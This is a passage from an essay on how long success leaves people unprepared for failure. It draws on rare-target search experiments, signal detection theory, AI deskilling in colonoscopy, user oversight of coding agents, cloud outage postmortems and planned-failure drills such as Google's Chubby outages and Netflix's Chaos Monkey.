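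Radiologists have much more time than the participants in these experiments. Fleck and Mitroff noted that radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, so a hasty key press should rarely cause a miss. They also cited a 2003 laboratory study in which the rarity of disease had no significant effect on accuracy. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, therefore ran their experiment in a working clinic. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal breast screening workload, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in one session, in which half the cases had cancer. The clinic's readers had missed 30 percent of the cancers, compared with 12 percent in the later session.

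Because the cancers were the same, they cannot have been harder to see in the clinic. But radiologists in the later session knew they were in a study and that no woman would have to return for further tests because of their answer. Either could have made them more willing to report a cancer. Even so, this is much stronger evidence than the laboratory searches, since it concerns experts doing their own job.

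People are also more likely to miss a particular kind of target when it rarely appears. Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect* studied this using millions of searches from a computer game in which players inspect baggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of the game's 78 illegal items turned up less than 0.15 percent of the time. Players spotted those 30 items only 27 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time.

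An operator who deals with common faults every day may therefore still overlook an unusual one. Players may have missed the rarest items because they had stopped expecting them, or because they hadn't seen them often enough to learn what they looked like. The argument about success includes both a change of belief and a lack of practice, and the game data do not separate the two.

### How rarity shifts the threshold for reporting

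Signal detection theory distinguishes between people's ability to tell when a target is present and their readiness to report one. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, describe it as one of the most successful quantitative theories of human performance. Under the theory, each picture gives the observer an impression of some strength, x. Impressions from pictures without a target vary around 0, and those from pictures with a target vary around a higher value, d′. Both sets of impressions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The larger d′ is, the better the observer can tell the two kinds of picture apart, so d′ measures sensitivity.

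The curves overlap, so the observer has to choose a threshold and report a target whenever the impression exceeds it. A low threshold produces false alarms and a high one produces misses. An impression of strength x is exp(d′x − d′²/2) times as likely to come from a picture with a target as from one without. If a share p of the pictures contains a target, the odds against one beforehand are (1 − p)/p. An observer who wants to make as few errors as possible should report a target when the first number is larger than the second. Taking logarithms gives the best threshold:

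threshold = d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)/d′

Bayes' rule applies here too, and the base rate determines how much evidence the observer needs. The table shows the result for a sensitivity of 2.5 when a miss and a false alarm are equally bad.

| Pictures with a target | Best threshold | Targets missed | False alarms among the other pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.25 | 11% | 11% |
| 10% | 2.13 | 36% | 1.7% |
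| 2% | 2.81 | 62% | 0.25% |
| 1% | 3.09 | 72% | 0.1% |

If one picture in 100 has a target, an ideal observer with this sensitivity would thus miss 72 of the 100 targets in 10,000 pictures and raise about 10 false alarms. Keeping the threshold at 1.25 would reduce the misses to about 11 but produce more than 1,000 false alarms. Many of the extra misses in the experiments could therefore be a correct response to how rare targets are rather than a sign of carelessness.

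Misses in the 2005 study rose from 7 to 30 percent, much less than the rise from 11 to 72 percent. The participants may have had a sensitivity above 2.5, cared more about misses than about false alarms, or adjusted their threshold too little. Fleck and Mitroff's figures allow a closer comparison because they include false alarms, which fell from 0.70 to 0.06 percent as tools became rarer. Without the correction key, the average rates imply a sensitivity of about 3.7 at all three levels of rarity, so people became more reluctant to report a tool but no worse at telling one from a toy. The best threshold would have risen by about 1.04 between the conditions where tools were most common and rarest, while the participants' threshold rose by about 0.78. The estimate is rough because it depends on only about six false alarms in the rarest condition.

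The theory describes when people answer "yes" but not how they reach that answer. The same numbers could arise because people deliberately demand more evidence or because they press "no" out of habit, and the correction key helps only with the habit.

Missing a cancer or a bomb is also much worse than raising a false alarm, so the two errors should not be weighted equally. If a miss is k times as bad as a false alarm, the observer should divide the odds against a target by k when setting the threshold. With one target in 100 pictures and misses 99 times as bad, the best threshold returns to 1.25 and the miss rate to 11 percent. An organisation can offset rarity by making clear how much worse a miss is, if it is willing to pay to investigate 1,000 false alarms in every 10,000 pictures. Blaming operators for every needless shutdown encourages them to avoid false alarms at the risk of more misses.

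Success-induced unpreparedness requires more than this sensible caution. People must also come to think failures are rarer than they are. Suppose one picture in 100 contains a target, but after a long quiet period an observer believes the figure is one in 1,000. With a sensitivity of 2.5, and if misses and false alarms are equally bad, this mistaken belief raises the threshold to about 4.0 and increases the miss rate from 72 to about 93 percent. Only that increase comes from overconfidence. To separate the two effects, experimenters would have to ask participants how often they expected a target. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, the screen showed how common tools would be before each set of pictures.

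### Doctors and programmers who work with AI

Laboratory sessions are too short to show much skill decay. In another experiment in the 1992 report, software took over one of the three cockpit jobs for ten minutes at a time, and participants did that job no worse when they took it back. Researchers can study longer periods in hospitals that introduce AI.

The colonoscopy study that Gan and Gan cite is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Four Polish centres had begun using AI that marks possible growths on the screen during the examination. Doctors still did some procedures without it, and the researchers compared those done in the three months after its introduction with procedures from the three months before. Adenoma detection fell from 28.4 percent of 795 patients to 22.4 percent of 648. The 95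 percent confidence interval for the fall runs from about 1.5 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

All 19 doctors were highly experienced, which makes a decline within a few months surprising. If they had become less practised at searching for themselves, or had come to rely on the AI to show them where to look, it would support the claim that good automation weakens the skills of the people who use it. However, patients were not randomly assigned to the period before or after AI was introduced, or to procedures with or without it. Doctors may have used the AI for patients who seemed more likely to have growths and examined the others unaided, which would lower the rate at which they found growths without AI even if their skills had not declined. A trial that randomly gave some doctors AI and then tested all of them without it would show whether using AI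 weakens their skills.

The study also differs from the argument about success because the AI took over part of the doctors' work every day, so they could lose practice without a long period free of failures. Bainbridge treated automation and success as separate causes of lost skill, and this study is evidence about automation.

Programmers who use coding agents, AI systems that write and run software with little supervision, have to decide how closely to watch them. Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, normally asks for permission before it takes certain actions, but users can let it approve its own. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic (2026) reported that new users chose full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and that this rose to more than 40 percent among experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often,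 in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.)

The first figure looks like growing complacency, but the second does not fit that explanation. Anthropic interprets the figures as people moving from approving each action to letting the agent work and stepping in when they see a problem. That may be better supervision than clicking "yes" dozens of times. Anthropic has separately said that users approve 93 percent of permission requests. A person who approves nearly everything has little reason to read each request carefully, but the approval rate does not prove inattention, since nearly all the requests may have been harmless.

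Users may also interrupt more often without being more vigilant. Someone who no longer approves each step can only object by interrupting, so some interruptions may replace refusals. Others may be changes of mind about the task. Vu and colleagues describe an experiment in which people intervened more than necessary when automation greatly exceeded their own abilities, because they felt they were contributing too little. Experienced users also chose to keep using the product, so they may have differed from other users from the start. To find out whether experience makes users worse at catching errors, researchers would have to insert known errors into the agent's work and count how many new and experienced users notice them.

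### Test images in airport screening

Airports already do something like this with baggage screeners. Threat image projection software inserts an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the scan of a real passenger's bag. Screeners who flag the item see a message that it was a test, and those who let it through see a message that they missed it. They cannot know which threats are real until they respond, so they have to treat every one as real. Managers also get a record of how well each screener detects threats that would otherwise rarely appear.

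Signal detection theory explains why test images might work. Suppose that one bag in 10,000 contains a real threat. A screener with a sensitivity of 2.5 who tries to make as few total errors as possible would miss more than 99 percent of threats. If test images raise the rate to one bag in 50, the same screener would miss about 62 percent, but would also make about 25 needless searches for every 10,000 bags. These figures are only an illustration, but they show that test images can help even if screeners become no better at telling threats from harmless items.

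*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce misses of rare targets. It did not help to slow people down, have two people search together, or add a different, more common kind of target. People detected more targets only when the long runs in which targets were rare were interrupted by short bursts in which targets were frequent and people learned whether they were right. False alarms also rose, which would be expected if the bursts made people more willing to report a target but no better at telling whether one was there.

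That result supports the airport system's use of extra targets and immediate feedback. But common targets did not help people find different, rare ones, so a screener who becomes good at spotting the guns in the test library may still miss an unfamiliar bomb. The game players also found familiar items but overlooked the rarest ones. An airport would need to keep adding unusual threats to the library, including ones that no passenger has yet carried.

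Australia has about 115 cases of breast cancer per 100,000 people. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested whether inserting cases with known answers would help examiners catch the real ones. This method did no better than having two people examine each image. A second reader takes more time but does not add false images to the workload. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the tendency to miss rare targets as stubborn, and notes that it affects trained airport officers and drivers looking out for rare hazards, as well as people in laboratories.

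Measuring whether test images help screeners find real weapons is much harder. Real threats are so rare that an airport might wait years for enough of them, and nobody records the ones that pass unnoticed. A high score on the test images shows that a screener can detect those images under working conditions, which is still more than an airport could learn from a year in which nobody found a bomb.

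### Diagnosis and recovery by teams

In all these experiments, the participants knew what a fault or target looked like and what to do about it. For example, a drifting pointer meant that the software had failed, and pressing the right key corrected it. The crew at Three Mile Island, by contrast, noticed within minutes that something was wrong but misunderstood it for more than two hours. No participant had to decide whether a safeguard had failed or something outside the system, such as an attacker, was the cause, so the experiments did not test whether past success leads people to blame outside causes.

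The participants also mostly worked alone. Someone on a team may doubt the accepted explanation, as the control room operators at Fukushima did, but the team may not pass that doubt on to the people in charge. The experiments do not reproduce what managers do over years of success either, such as cutting training or leaving a procedure unwritten. Vu and colleagues observe that automation research typically studies perceptual and motor tasks, often in emergencies. They also report that people take longer to resume control when they feel no time pressure, which could matter in a failure that begins slowly.

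Apart from some experiments on pilot training, researchers have mostly measured whether people notice a failure, not how well they recover from it. Researchers could test the argument directly by putting crews on a simulator of a power plant or a computing service. All crews would receive the same training and then work the same number of shifts, but some would see no faults during those shifts while others would face occasional ones. Every crew would then meet a new fault whose early signs could indicate either a broken safeguard or an outside attack. The experimenters would record each crew's first explanation, how long it took to abandon a wrong one, and the damage done in the meantime.

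If the crews with quiet shifts blamed the attack more often, the cause could be their belief in the system's record or their lack of practice. To find out which, experimenters could have a third set of crews practise the occasional faults but tell them that the real system had run for twenty years without one. If these crews did as badly as the crews with quiet shifts, belief in the record would be the likelier cause. If they did as well as the crews that had faced faults, the cause would be lack of practice, and more drills should help even people who remain convinced that the system is safe.

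## Cloud outages, 2017 to 2025: suspected attacks and untested recoveries

Nobody has run this experiment, but on 18 November 2025 engineers at Cloudflare had to make a similar judgement about whether a safeguard had broken or an outsider was attacking. Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors, where it blocks malicious traffic and keeps copies of pages so that they load faster. When the network began to fail, thousands of people reported trouble with sites such as X, Spotify and OpenAI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The fault was in a product that Cloudflare sells to protect its customers, but some of the engineers thought attackers were responsible.

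Cloud companies often publish postmortems that time events to the minute, which makes it possible to separate two kinds of delay. Diagnosis is slow when engineers misread the cause of a failure. Recovery is slow when they know the cause but have no practised way to restore the service. Customers lose time to both:

hours lost per year = outages per year × (hours to diagnose + hours to recover)

Suppose a service fails four times a year and engineers restore it within half an hour each time, so customers lose two hours a year. After improvements it fails only once every two years, but each outage lasts six hours. Customers now lose an average of three hours a year, although the service fails an eighth as often.

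### An oversized file at Cloudflare

Cloudflare (2025) published its postmortem on the day of the outage. The failure began in Bot Management, which uses a machine-learning model to estimate how likely each request to a website is to have come from an automated program. The model bases its estimate on about 60 traits of the request, called features. Every few minutes, software generates a new file of features and sends it to every machine in the network so that the model can keep up with new kinds of attack.

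At 11:05 (UTC, like all the Cloudflare times here), engineers changed the permissions on the database behind this file. The query that built the file did not specify which set of tables to list, because until then it had access to only one. The change gave it access to a second set, so it returned duplicate entries. The software that handled web traffic had reserved memory for at most 200 features. When it received a file with more, it crashed on an error that its programmers had not provided for.

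Cloudflare was applying new permissions to the database one part at a time. Every five minutes the query produced a good file or a bad one, depending on whether it ran on an updated part, so the network failed, recovered and failed again. Once every part had been updated, the failure became continuous.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:28 | Visitors to customers' websites began to see errors |
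| 11:31 to 11:35 | An automated test detected the fault, and engineers started investigating and opened an incident call |
| 11:32 to 13:05 | Engineers investigated high traffic and errors at Workers KV, a data store that other Cloudflare services rely on, and tried to relieve it by managing traffic and limiting accounts |
| 13:05 | Engineers switched Workers KV and a login service to an older version of the traffic software, which reduced the errors |
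| 13:37 | Engineers were confident that the feature file was the trigger |
| 14:24 | They stopped the production of new files and confirmed that an old one worked |
| 14:30 | They had sent a good file to the whole network, and most traffic returned to normal |
| 17:06 | The last affected services recovered |

### Why engineers suspected an attack

The network's repeated recoveries were confusing because they were, in Cloudflare's words, "very unusual behavior for an internal error". A faulty program usually stays broken until someone repairs it, whereas an attacker can pause and resume an attack.

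Then Cloudflare's status page, which tells customers whether its services are working, went down too. Another company hosts that page so that a fault in Cloudflare's network cannot affect it. An internal fault could therefore explain both failures only if they happened together by chance, while an attack on both could easily explain them, so some of the engineers concluded that Cloudflare was under attack. Hosting the page separately was a sensible safeguard, but it made this mistaken conclusion more convincing.

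Cloudflare later called the status page's failure a coincidence and did not say what had caused it. A surge of customers checking a status page can overload it, which would connect the two failures without an attacker, but Cloudflare has published nothing to show whether this happened.

In their internal chat, Cloudflare engineers worried that the outage was part of a recent series of attacks by Aisuru, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices such as routers and cameras). Its operators use it for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a target with more traffic than it can handle. The company hinted at this suspicion publicly during the outage, when a spokesperson told Computer Weekly that it had seen "a spike in unusual traffic" and did not yet know the cause. Later that day, a spokesperson said there was no evidence of an attack, according to PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Outage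 Darkens Vast Portions of the Web*.

High traffic was weak evidence of an attack, because programs and people retry when a service fails. Retries contributed to a second problem that afternoon, when a backlog of logins overwhelmed Cloudflare's customer dashboard between 14:40 and 15:30.

Cloudflare has not said when its engineers gave up the attack theory, or exactly what persuaded them. The on-off pattern disappeared once every run produced a bad file, which should have helped. So should the switch at 13:05, since an older version of the same software would be unlikely to withstand a flood of traffic much better than the new one. Cloudflare (2025) announced in its public status log at 13:09 that it had identified the issue, 28 minutes before it was confident about the file, according to its postmortem. That announcement may have referred only to the services it had just switched. At 11:48,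 Cloudflare had described the problem in the same log as an "internal service degradation", so either it was not committed to the attack theory or it was describing only the symptoms.

Engineers had dismissed the same suspicion much faster in Cloudflare's previous global outage. Graham-Cumming (2019), in *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*, writes that they at first speculated about a kind of attack they had never seen. The cause was a badly written firewall rule that used up the machines' processing power. Fifteen minutes after the first alert, live data from one machine showed that the firewall was responsible, and the engineers ruled out an attack, which would not normally make the firewall use so much processing power. The symptoms were also steady, so the engineers could detect the fault whenever they took a measurement.

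The error message from the software that crashed in 2025 showed only that an operation had failed, with no mention of the feature file. Gergely Orosz argues in his newsletter article *Cloudflare takes down half the internet* that a clearer log entry with an automatic alert would have saved an hour or two. He is also sure that the engineers would have found the fault much faster if the status page had stayed up. That is plausible, but besides suspecting an attack, they also spent time treating Workers KV as the source of the trouble when it was only one of the services affected.

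### Whether the suspicion was reasonable

Cloudflare's engineers had good reason to think about attacks. According to Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet* (2025), Aisuru had launched more than 3,300 exceptionally large attacks since the start of the year, about 11 a day. One in October reached 29.7 terabits per second, a world record and more than four times the botnet's peak in May.

But Cloudflare's defences had stopped all of these attacks automatically. For the diagnosis, the engineers needed to know how often attacks got through, which they could not work out from the number of attempts alone. By the rule of three, 3,300 attacks without a success are compatible with a success rate of up to 3/3,300, or about 0.09 percent. At 11 attacks a day, that would allow one successful attack roughly every 100 days. The record therefore could not rule out an attack, and because the attacks were growing,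 past results did not reliably predict the next one.

The details fitted Aisuru less well. Its attacks typically held their peak for only 30 to 70 seconds, whereas Cloudflare's network was failing and recovering on a five-minute cycle. Cloudflare published the figure for peak duration after the outage, but based it on traffic recorded by early November.

Internal faults had disrupted Cloudflare more than attacks had. The firewall rule had caused the 2019 outage, and in June 2025 Cloudflare had another large outage when the storage behind Workers KV failed, partly because of an outside supplier. The June outage may explain why engineers looked at Workers KV first in November. Two later outages also began with the company's own changes. The one on 5 December 2025 came from changes meant to protect customers against a newly found vulnerability. The one on 20 February 2026 came from an attempt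 to automate a risky manual task (Cloudflare, 2026).

It was therefore reasonable to check for an attack at once, especially after the status page failed, but unwise to keep assuming one for long. It is less clear whether Cloudflare's past success encouraged the suspicion. By the 2025 outage, the company had gone more than six years without losing most of its core traffic, which could have made an internal fault of that size seem implausible. But it has not released anything its engineers wrote before the outage that expresses this belief, and their daily experience of attacks explains the suspicion at least as well. The 2019 outage doesn't help decide between these explanations, because it also followed six years without a global outage.

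The habit of suspecting an attack is also common outside Cloudflare. *Brief thoughts on the recent Cloudflare outage*, a post on the blog Surfing Complexity, jokingly remarks on how often engineers ask whether a surprising surge of errors is a DDoS attack. If engineers ask this at companies with both good and bad reliability records, a long run of success isn't needed to explain the habit.

The December outage lasted only about 25 minutes. The engineers may have responded faster because the November outage was fresh in their minds, which would fit the argument about success. They may also have been fast simply because they knew which change to reverse.

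### Recoveries that nobody had practised

Three other large outages lasted longer mainly because of the recovery. The first affected S3, the file storage service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017), on the morning of 28 February 2017 an employee entered an incorrect input in a command meant to remove a few servers, and it removed many more. Those servers ran much of the index that recorded where each file was kept and much of the subsystem that found space for new files, and both needed a full restart.

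AWS had designed S3 to keep working when it lost servers, and its staff routinely removed and replaced them. But in the larger regions they had not completely restarted either subsystem "for many years". S3 had grown enormously in that time, and restarting the subsystems and checking that the index was intact took longer than AWS expected. Customers could begin reading files again after almost three hours.

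Of these outages, the S3 outage best fits the argument's third claim. S3 had handled small failures so well that nobody needed to practise recovering from a large one. However, much of the delay may have come from S3's growth, and a rehearsed team would have had just as much data to check. AWS would still have learned from a rehearsal how long a restart took. The company already planned to divide the index into smaller parts that it could restart and test separately, but had scheduled the work for later that year.

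Facebook rehearsed large failures in "storm" drills, which took a service, a data centre or an entire region offline. But it had never simulated the loss of its global backbone, the fibre-optic network that joins its data centres, before the whole backbone went down on 4 October 2021. Facebook's *More details about the October 4 outage* (2021) explains that a maintenance command meant to measure the backbone's capacity disconnected all of it. A bug in a checking tool had let the command through. Facebook's name servers, which tell browsers where to find its sites, were still running. But they were designed to withdraw from the internet if they lost contact with the data centres, so nobody could reach them.

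The engineers needed the same network to connect to the data centres and make repairs, and many of their diagnostic tools stopped working without it. Their separate backup connection was also down. Facebook sent people to the buildings, where security measures slowed their entry and made the equipment hard to modify. The engineers could confirm the cause and restore the backbone only after they gained access to the equipment.

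The drills did help with the last stage. Restoring every service at once could have overloaded electrical systems and caused new crashes, but the engineers had practised bringing services back gradually, and Facebook reports that this went well. Its account suggests that this stage went better than the one staff had not rehearsed, but nobody can measure the difference without times for each stage.

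Facebook defended the security measures that had delayed it, accepting "a slower recovery from a hopefully rare event". The trade was deliberate, like the one the managers make in Gan and Gan's model, and it may have been right.

Engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) quickly diagnosed the outage of October 2025. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October, two copies of an automated program interfered with each other and erased the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) records that engineers had traced the problem to the address system by 12:38 a.m. and restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m.

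Customers still could not start new virtual servers. AWS can start one on a physical machine only if a subsystem called DropletWorkflow Manager holds a current lease, a kind of temporary registration, for that machine. The manager renews its leases through DynamoDB, so many had expired during the outage. When the database came back, the manager began replacing them all, but its attempts timed out before they finished, and it added new ones to the queue.

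Such a queue can get stuck, as an invented example shows. Suppose a manager can process 1,000 requests a minute and each request expires after five minutes. If 20,000 arrive together, it completes 5,000 before the other 15,000 expire and new copies of them join the back of the queue. If the manager still works through the expired copies, that takes another fifteen minutes, and by then the new copies have expired too. Normally only a few leases need replacing at once, so the problem would never appear in years of good service.

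AWS had "no established operational recovery procedure" for this. Engineers tried several remedies before they began limiting incoming work and restarting some of the manager's machines at 4:14 a.m. The manager had all its leases again by 5:28. Other systems then had to work through the backlog, and automatic health checks removed healthy equipment from service until engineers switched off part of that automation at 9:36.

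The subsystem without a procedure thus accounts directly for about three hours of the outage, and the backlog it left prolonged the rest. Past success may have kept AWS from seeing the need for a procedure, but the difficulty of imagining this particular failure may also have done so. AWS has since promised to test the manager's recovery regularly.

### Where the time went

The published times can be roughly divided into diagnosis and recovery. The total for Facebook comes from a conference talk, *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022).

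| Outage | Time to find the cause | Time from then to recovery | Larger delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon S3, February 2017 | Not published | Most of the 4 hours 17 minutes in total | Recovery |
| Cloudflare, July 2019 | 18 minutes from the faulty change | 9 minutes until traffic was normal | Diagnosis |
| Facebook, October 2021 | Not published | Most of about 6 hours in total | Recovery, mainly gaining access |
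| Amazon DynamoDB, October 2025 | 50 minutes | 13 hours 42 minutes | Recovery |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | 2 hours 9 minutes | 53 minutes for most traffic, 3 hours 29 minutes for everything | Diagnosis, for most traffic |

Diagnosis and recovery overlapped in these outages. Facebook's engineers had to get into the buildings before they could confirm the cause, and Amazon's had to diagnose several new faults during the recovery. In November 2025, Cloudflare switched some services to older software, which reduced the errors half an hour before it was confident of the cause. Like a symptom-based procedure, this limited the damage without a diagnosis.

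The most direct evidence that disuse slows a response comes from Cloudflare's 2019 outage. The engineers decided to switch off the firewall everywhere, but they could not log in to the control panel normally because the outage had also taken down the login service. They had to use a bypass they had rarely used or practised. Some later found that a security feature had disabled their accounts because they did not use the panel often enough. They switched off the firewall about five minutes after this was proposed, a delay that made up nearly a fifth of the 27-minute outage. After the 2025 outages, Cloudflare set up backup access to 18 key services and had more than 200 staff rehearse using it.

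Reliable systems may also recover slowly because the faults that remain are harder to fix. Surfing Complexity argues that automation eliminates familiar failures but adds complexity, which creates new ones that are rarer and sometimes much worse. Suppose a service has 100 faults a year, of which 98 take ten minutes to fix and two take five hours. The average repair takes about 16 minutes. If the company automates away the 98 easy faults, the average rises to five hours, even though its engineers are as skilled and alert as before. To show that success has made engineers worse at responding, researchers would have to compare how they handle equally difficult faults before and after a quiet period.

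### What companies leave out of postmortems

Companies decide for themselves what to publish. Surfing Complexity notes that they usually prefer to reveal less, because details invite criticism of their engineering. Orosz points out that AWS has not explained what first slowed one of the two programs that erased DynamoDB's address. When Communications of the ACM asked Facebook about its faulty checking tool, the company declined to add anything to its blog post.

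Cloudflare's postmortem for the November 2025 outage is unusually open, even including the internal chat about Aisuru, but it has gaps. It says the feature file doubled in size, yet doubling about 60 features gives only about 120, well below the limit of 200. Orosz reports that Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who had been on the incident call, wrote the first draft at home that evening and colleagues then checked it. Their memories were fresh, but they were describing their own decisions, and no outside investigator like the Kemeny Commission questioned them.

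Internal accounts can also become too simple. Klein's *The Time It Wasn't DNS* describes how people at Microsoft began to explain a global network outage in January 2023 as one engineer's mistake. The engineer had followed an official procedure, which colleagues had changed without the usual review. Its command was safe on two of the three makes of router that Microsoft used, but on the third it disrupted the whole network. Unaware of this, the engineer ran it again on another router 33 minutes later. Blaming only human error would have left out the misplaced trust that allowed the second disruption.

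Such omissions probably make diagnosis look faster than it was. A company has to explain a long recovery, because customers can see that its service is still down, but it can leave out a theory that its engineers held for half an hour and then dropped. AWS and Facebook don't mention suspecting an attack in their postmortems, which is weak evidence that nobody there suspected one.

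## Google's planned outages and the rehearsal of failure

Amazon learned how long S3 took to restart only when an outage forced a restart. Google has tried to make such discoveries earlier through planned outages of Chubby, a service that other Google software uses to coordinate its work. Chubby failed so seldom that other teams built services that could not run without it. Google therefore began taking Chubby down in any quarter when real failures had not used up its allowed downtime.

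### How a lock service works

Large online services run copies of the same program on many machines so that work continues when one breaks. For some jobs, only one copy can be in charge, because two copies that change the same data at once may overwrite each other's work. A lock service puts one copy in charge by granting it a lock that no other copy can hold at the same time.

Suppose three copies of a storage program start up and request the same lock from Chubby. The first to get it becomes the master and writes its address in a small Chubby file, where other programs can look it up. If the master crashes, it stops renewing its claim, Chubby frees the lock, and another copy takes over. If Chubby itself fails, no copy can become the new master, and other programs may be unable to find the existing one.

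Chubby also runs on several machines. According to Burrows (2006), in *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems*, an installation usually has five and keeps working as long as three of them do. Most installations served a single data centre, but a global one had its machines at distant sites. If each machine is out of action 1 percent of the time, and the machines fail independently, the chance that three of the five are down at once is

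10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² ≈ 0.00001

The 10 is the number of ways to pick three machines from five. The service would be down for about five minutes a year, although each machine would be down for more than three days. In practice, a software error or a network fault can stop several machines at once, but distance between the sites makes that less common.

### Thirteen minutes a quarter

Google sets targets for how much of the time a service should be usable, which Google's *Service Level Objectives* explains. With a target of 99.99 percent, the downtime allowed in a 90-day quarter is

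90 × 24 × 60 × 0.0001 ≈ 13 minutes

If real failures took up four of those minutes, Google could switch the service off for nine more and still meet the target. A 99.9 percent target would allow 130 minutes. A 99.999 percent target would allow 78 seconds, which many dependent programs might survive without anyone noticing a problem.

If a team builds a service that cannot run without Chubby, a planned outage exposes the weakness soon afterward. Suppose 20 teams a year build such a service, and each fixes the weakness after its first outage. If the global installation fails only once in five years, about 100 services stop together. With a planned outage every quarter, about five stop each time.

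If every outage lasts nine minutes, the total time lost is about the same with or without planned outages, because each service stops once. But planned outages let Google choose the hour, stop early if the harm is too great, and deal with five teams in trouble instead of 100. A real failure might also last much longer than nine minutes. Planned outages make a rare event common enough for people to expect it, like the test images that airports insert into baggage scans.

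Google's engineers had found that "users build on the reality of what you offer" and pay less attention to what the provider promises, so reminding the other teams that Chubby's target was below 100 percent might not have been enough. Besides planned outages, Google suggests refusing some requests on purpose, or designing a service so that it runs no faster when few people are using it.

### Whether reliability caused the dependence

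Google blames Chubby's good record for giving other teams a false sense of security. This fits two claims in the argument about success, that people come to think failure is implausible and that they never build a way to cope with it. In this case the system's users were unprepared, while its operators knew it could fail.

Burrows's earlier account suggests another explanation. On a sample of installations, Google recorded 61 outages in a combined 700 days, or about one every eleven or twelve days for each installation. Of these, 52 lasted less than 30 seconds, which most programs could tolerate. Yet developers were inclined to treat Chubby as if it were always available. One team's system, which ran on hundreds of machines, began a recovery procedure lasting tens of minutes whenever Chubby's own machines chose a new master, a process that normally took seconds. Many developers made their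 programs crash when told of such a change.

Chubby's master changed often, so a long period without such changes cannot explain why these developers handled them badly. Burrows thought that developers rarely considered the probability of failure. This inattention may explain why teams built services that depended on Chubby, but they did not discover the dependence because global failures were rare.

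By 2006 Google was already using three milder remedies. Chubby's engineers reviewed other teams' plans, supplied ready-made code that shielded programs from Chubby outages, and used the postmortem of each outage to make other programs less sensitive to the next one. Google later added planned outages, which suggests that advice and reviews had not been enough for the global installation.

### Disaster tests, random shutdowns and recovery drills

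Other methods of staging failures address different parts of the argument.

| Method | What it tests | Weakness it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Google's planned outages | Whether other services can run without Chubby | Belief that a failure is implausible, and missing fallbacks |
| Google's disaster tests and Amazon's GameDays | Whether staff can restore systems and keep the business running | Lapsed practice and untried procedures |
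| Google's "Wheel of Misfortune" | Whether engineers can work out what is wrong in a role-played incident | Misread signs |
| Netflix's Chaos Monkey | Whether software survives the loss of a server | Missing spare capacity |
| Meta's recovery drills | Whether engineers can use tools they rarely need | Lapsed practice and slow recovery |

Google's engineers founded its Disaster Recovery Testing programme (DiRT) in 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. For several days each year, staff break live systems and keep key experts and managers from helping. *Weathering the Unexpected*, by Kripa Krishnan, who ran the programme, describes a simulated earthquake near the company's headquarters in Mountain View, California. The testers took down a nearby data centre. Some teams had planned to move their services to their own workstations, but the testers had disconnected the headquarters too.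 The outage also broke the systems that checked people's identities, which locked most teams out of their workstations.

The tests exposed faults in procedures that had looked complete on paper. During one simulated power cut, staff at a data centre had to buy diesel without the managers who usually approved such purchases. Nobody there knew where to find the emergency spending procedure, so an employee offered to put the six-figure bill on a personal credit card. In the first DiRT exercise, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. More than 100 did so in the next, and Google learned that the line could hold only 40 callers.

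Amazon had begun its GameDays a few years earlier. Jesse Robbins, who designed them, had trained as a firefighter and borrowed from how fire crews rehearse. Staff knew a large exercise was coming, but not which data centre they would lose or exactly when. Robbins's team then cut the power to a real facility and left people to follow their normal procedures. Sometimes the shutdown also disabled the tools staff needed to see what had failed, the same problem Facebook's engineers faced in 2021.

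Netflix made smaller failures routine with Chaos Monkey, a program that picks servers at random and shuts them down. *Chaos Engineering* (2017), by members of Netflix's team, explains that the program runs only in working hours, when engineers can respond quickly. Ali Basiri, a member of that team, told TechHQ's *How Netflix pioneered Chaos Engineering* that the company wanted servers to fail too regularly for anyone to ignore. By 2017 all Netflix engineers were designing their services to withstand these failures.

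This changed how people built software, but it gave them little practice in handling emergencies. *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018) describes the usual experiment. Engineers predict that losing one server will not affect the number of videos that customers start each second, then shut one down and compare the figures. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes a platform that generates and runs such experiments automatically. If the software passes, no engineer has to do anything, so success leaves people with less experience of failure, as Bainbridge would have predicted.

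Google's *Being On-Call* warns of "operational underload", in which a system is so quiet that engineers lose touch with it, become overconfident or underconfident, and discover gaps in their knowledge only during an incident. To prevent this, Google keeps teams small enough that each engineer is on call at least once or twice a quarter. Like the shifts that American reactor operators must work, this guarantees time on duty but not practice with failures. Google therefore adds the Wheel of Misfortune, in which engineers talk their way through an incident as in a role-playing game. The exercise takes few resources and lets them practise diagnosis, but it cannot test whether a recovery tool works.

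Meta, Facebook's parent company, nearly had a large outage that required such a tool. Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues (2026), in *(Almost) Fail & Tell*, describe a faulty update to the software that starts and stops programs in one of its data centres. The faulty software stopped programs that should have kept running, including a data store it needed. The software then stopped working, and engineers could not undo the update because they needed the same software to undo it.

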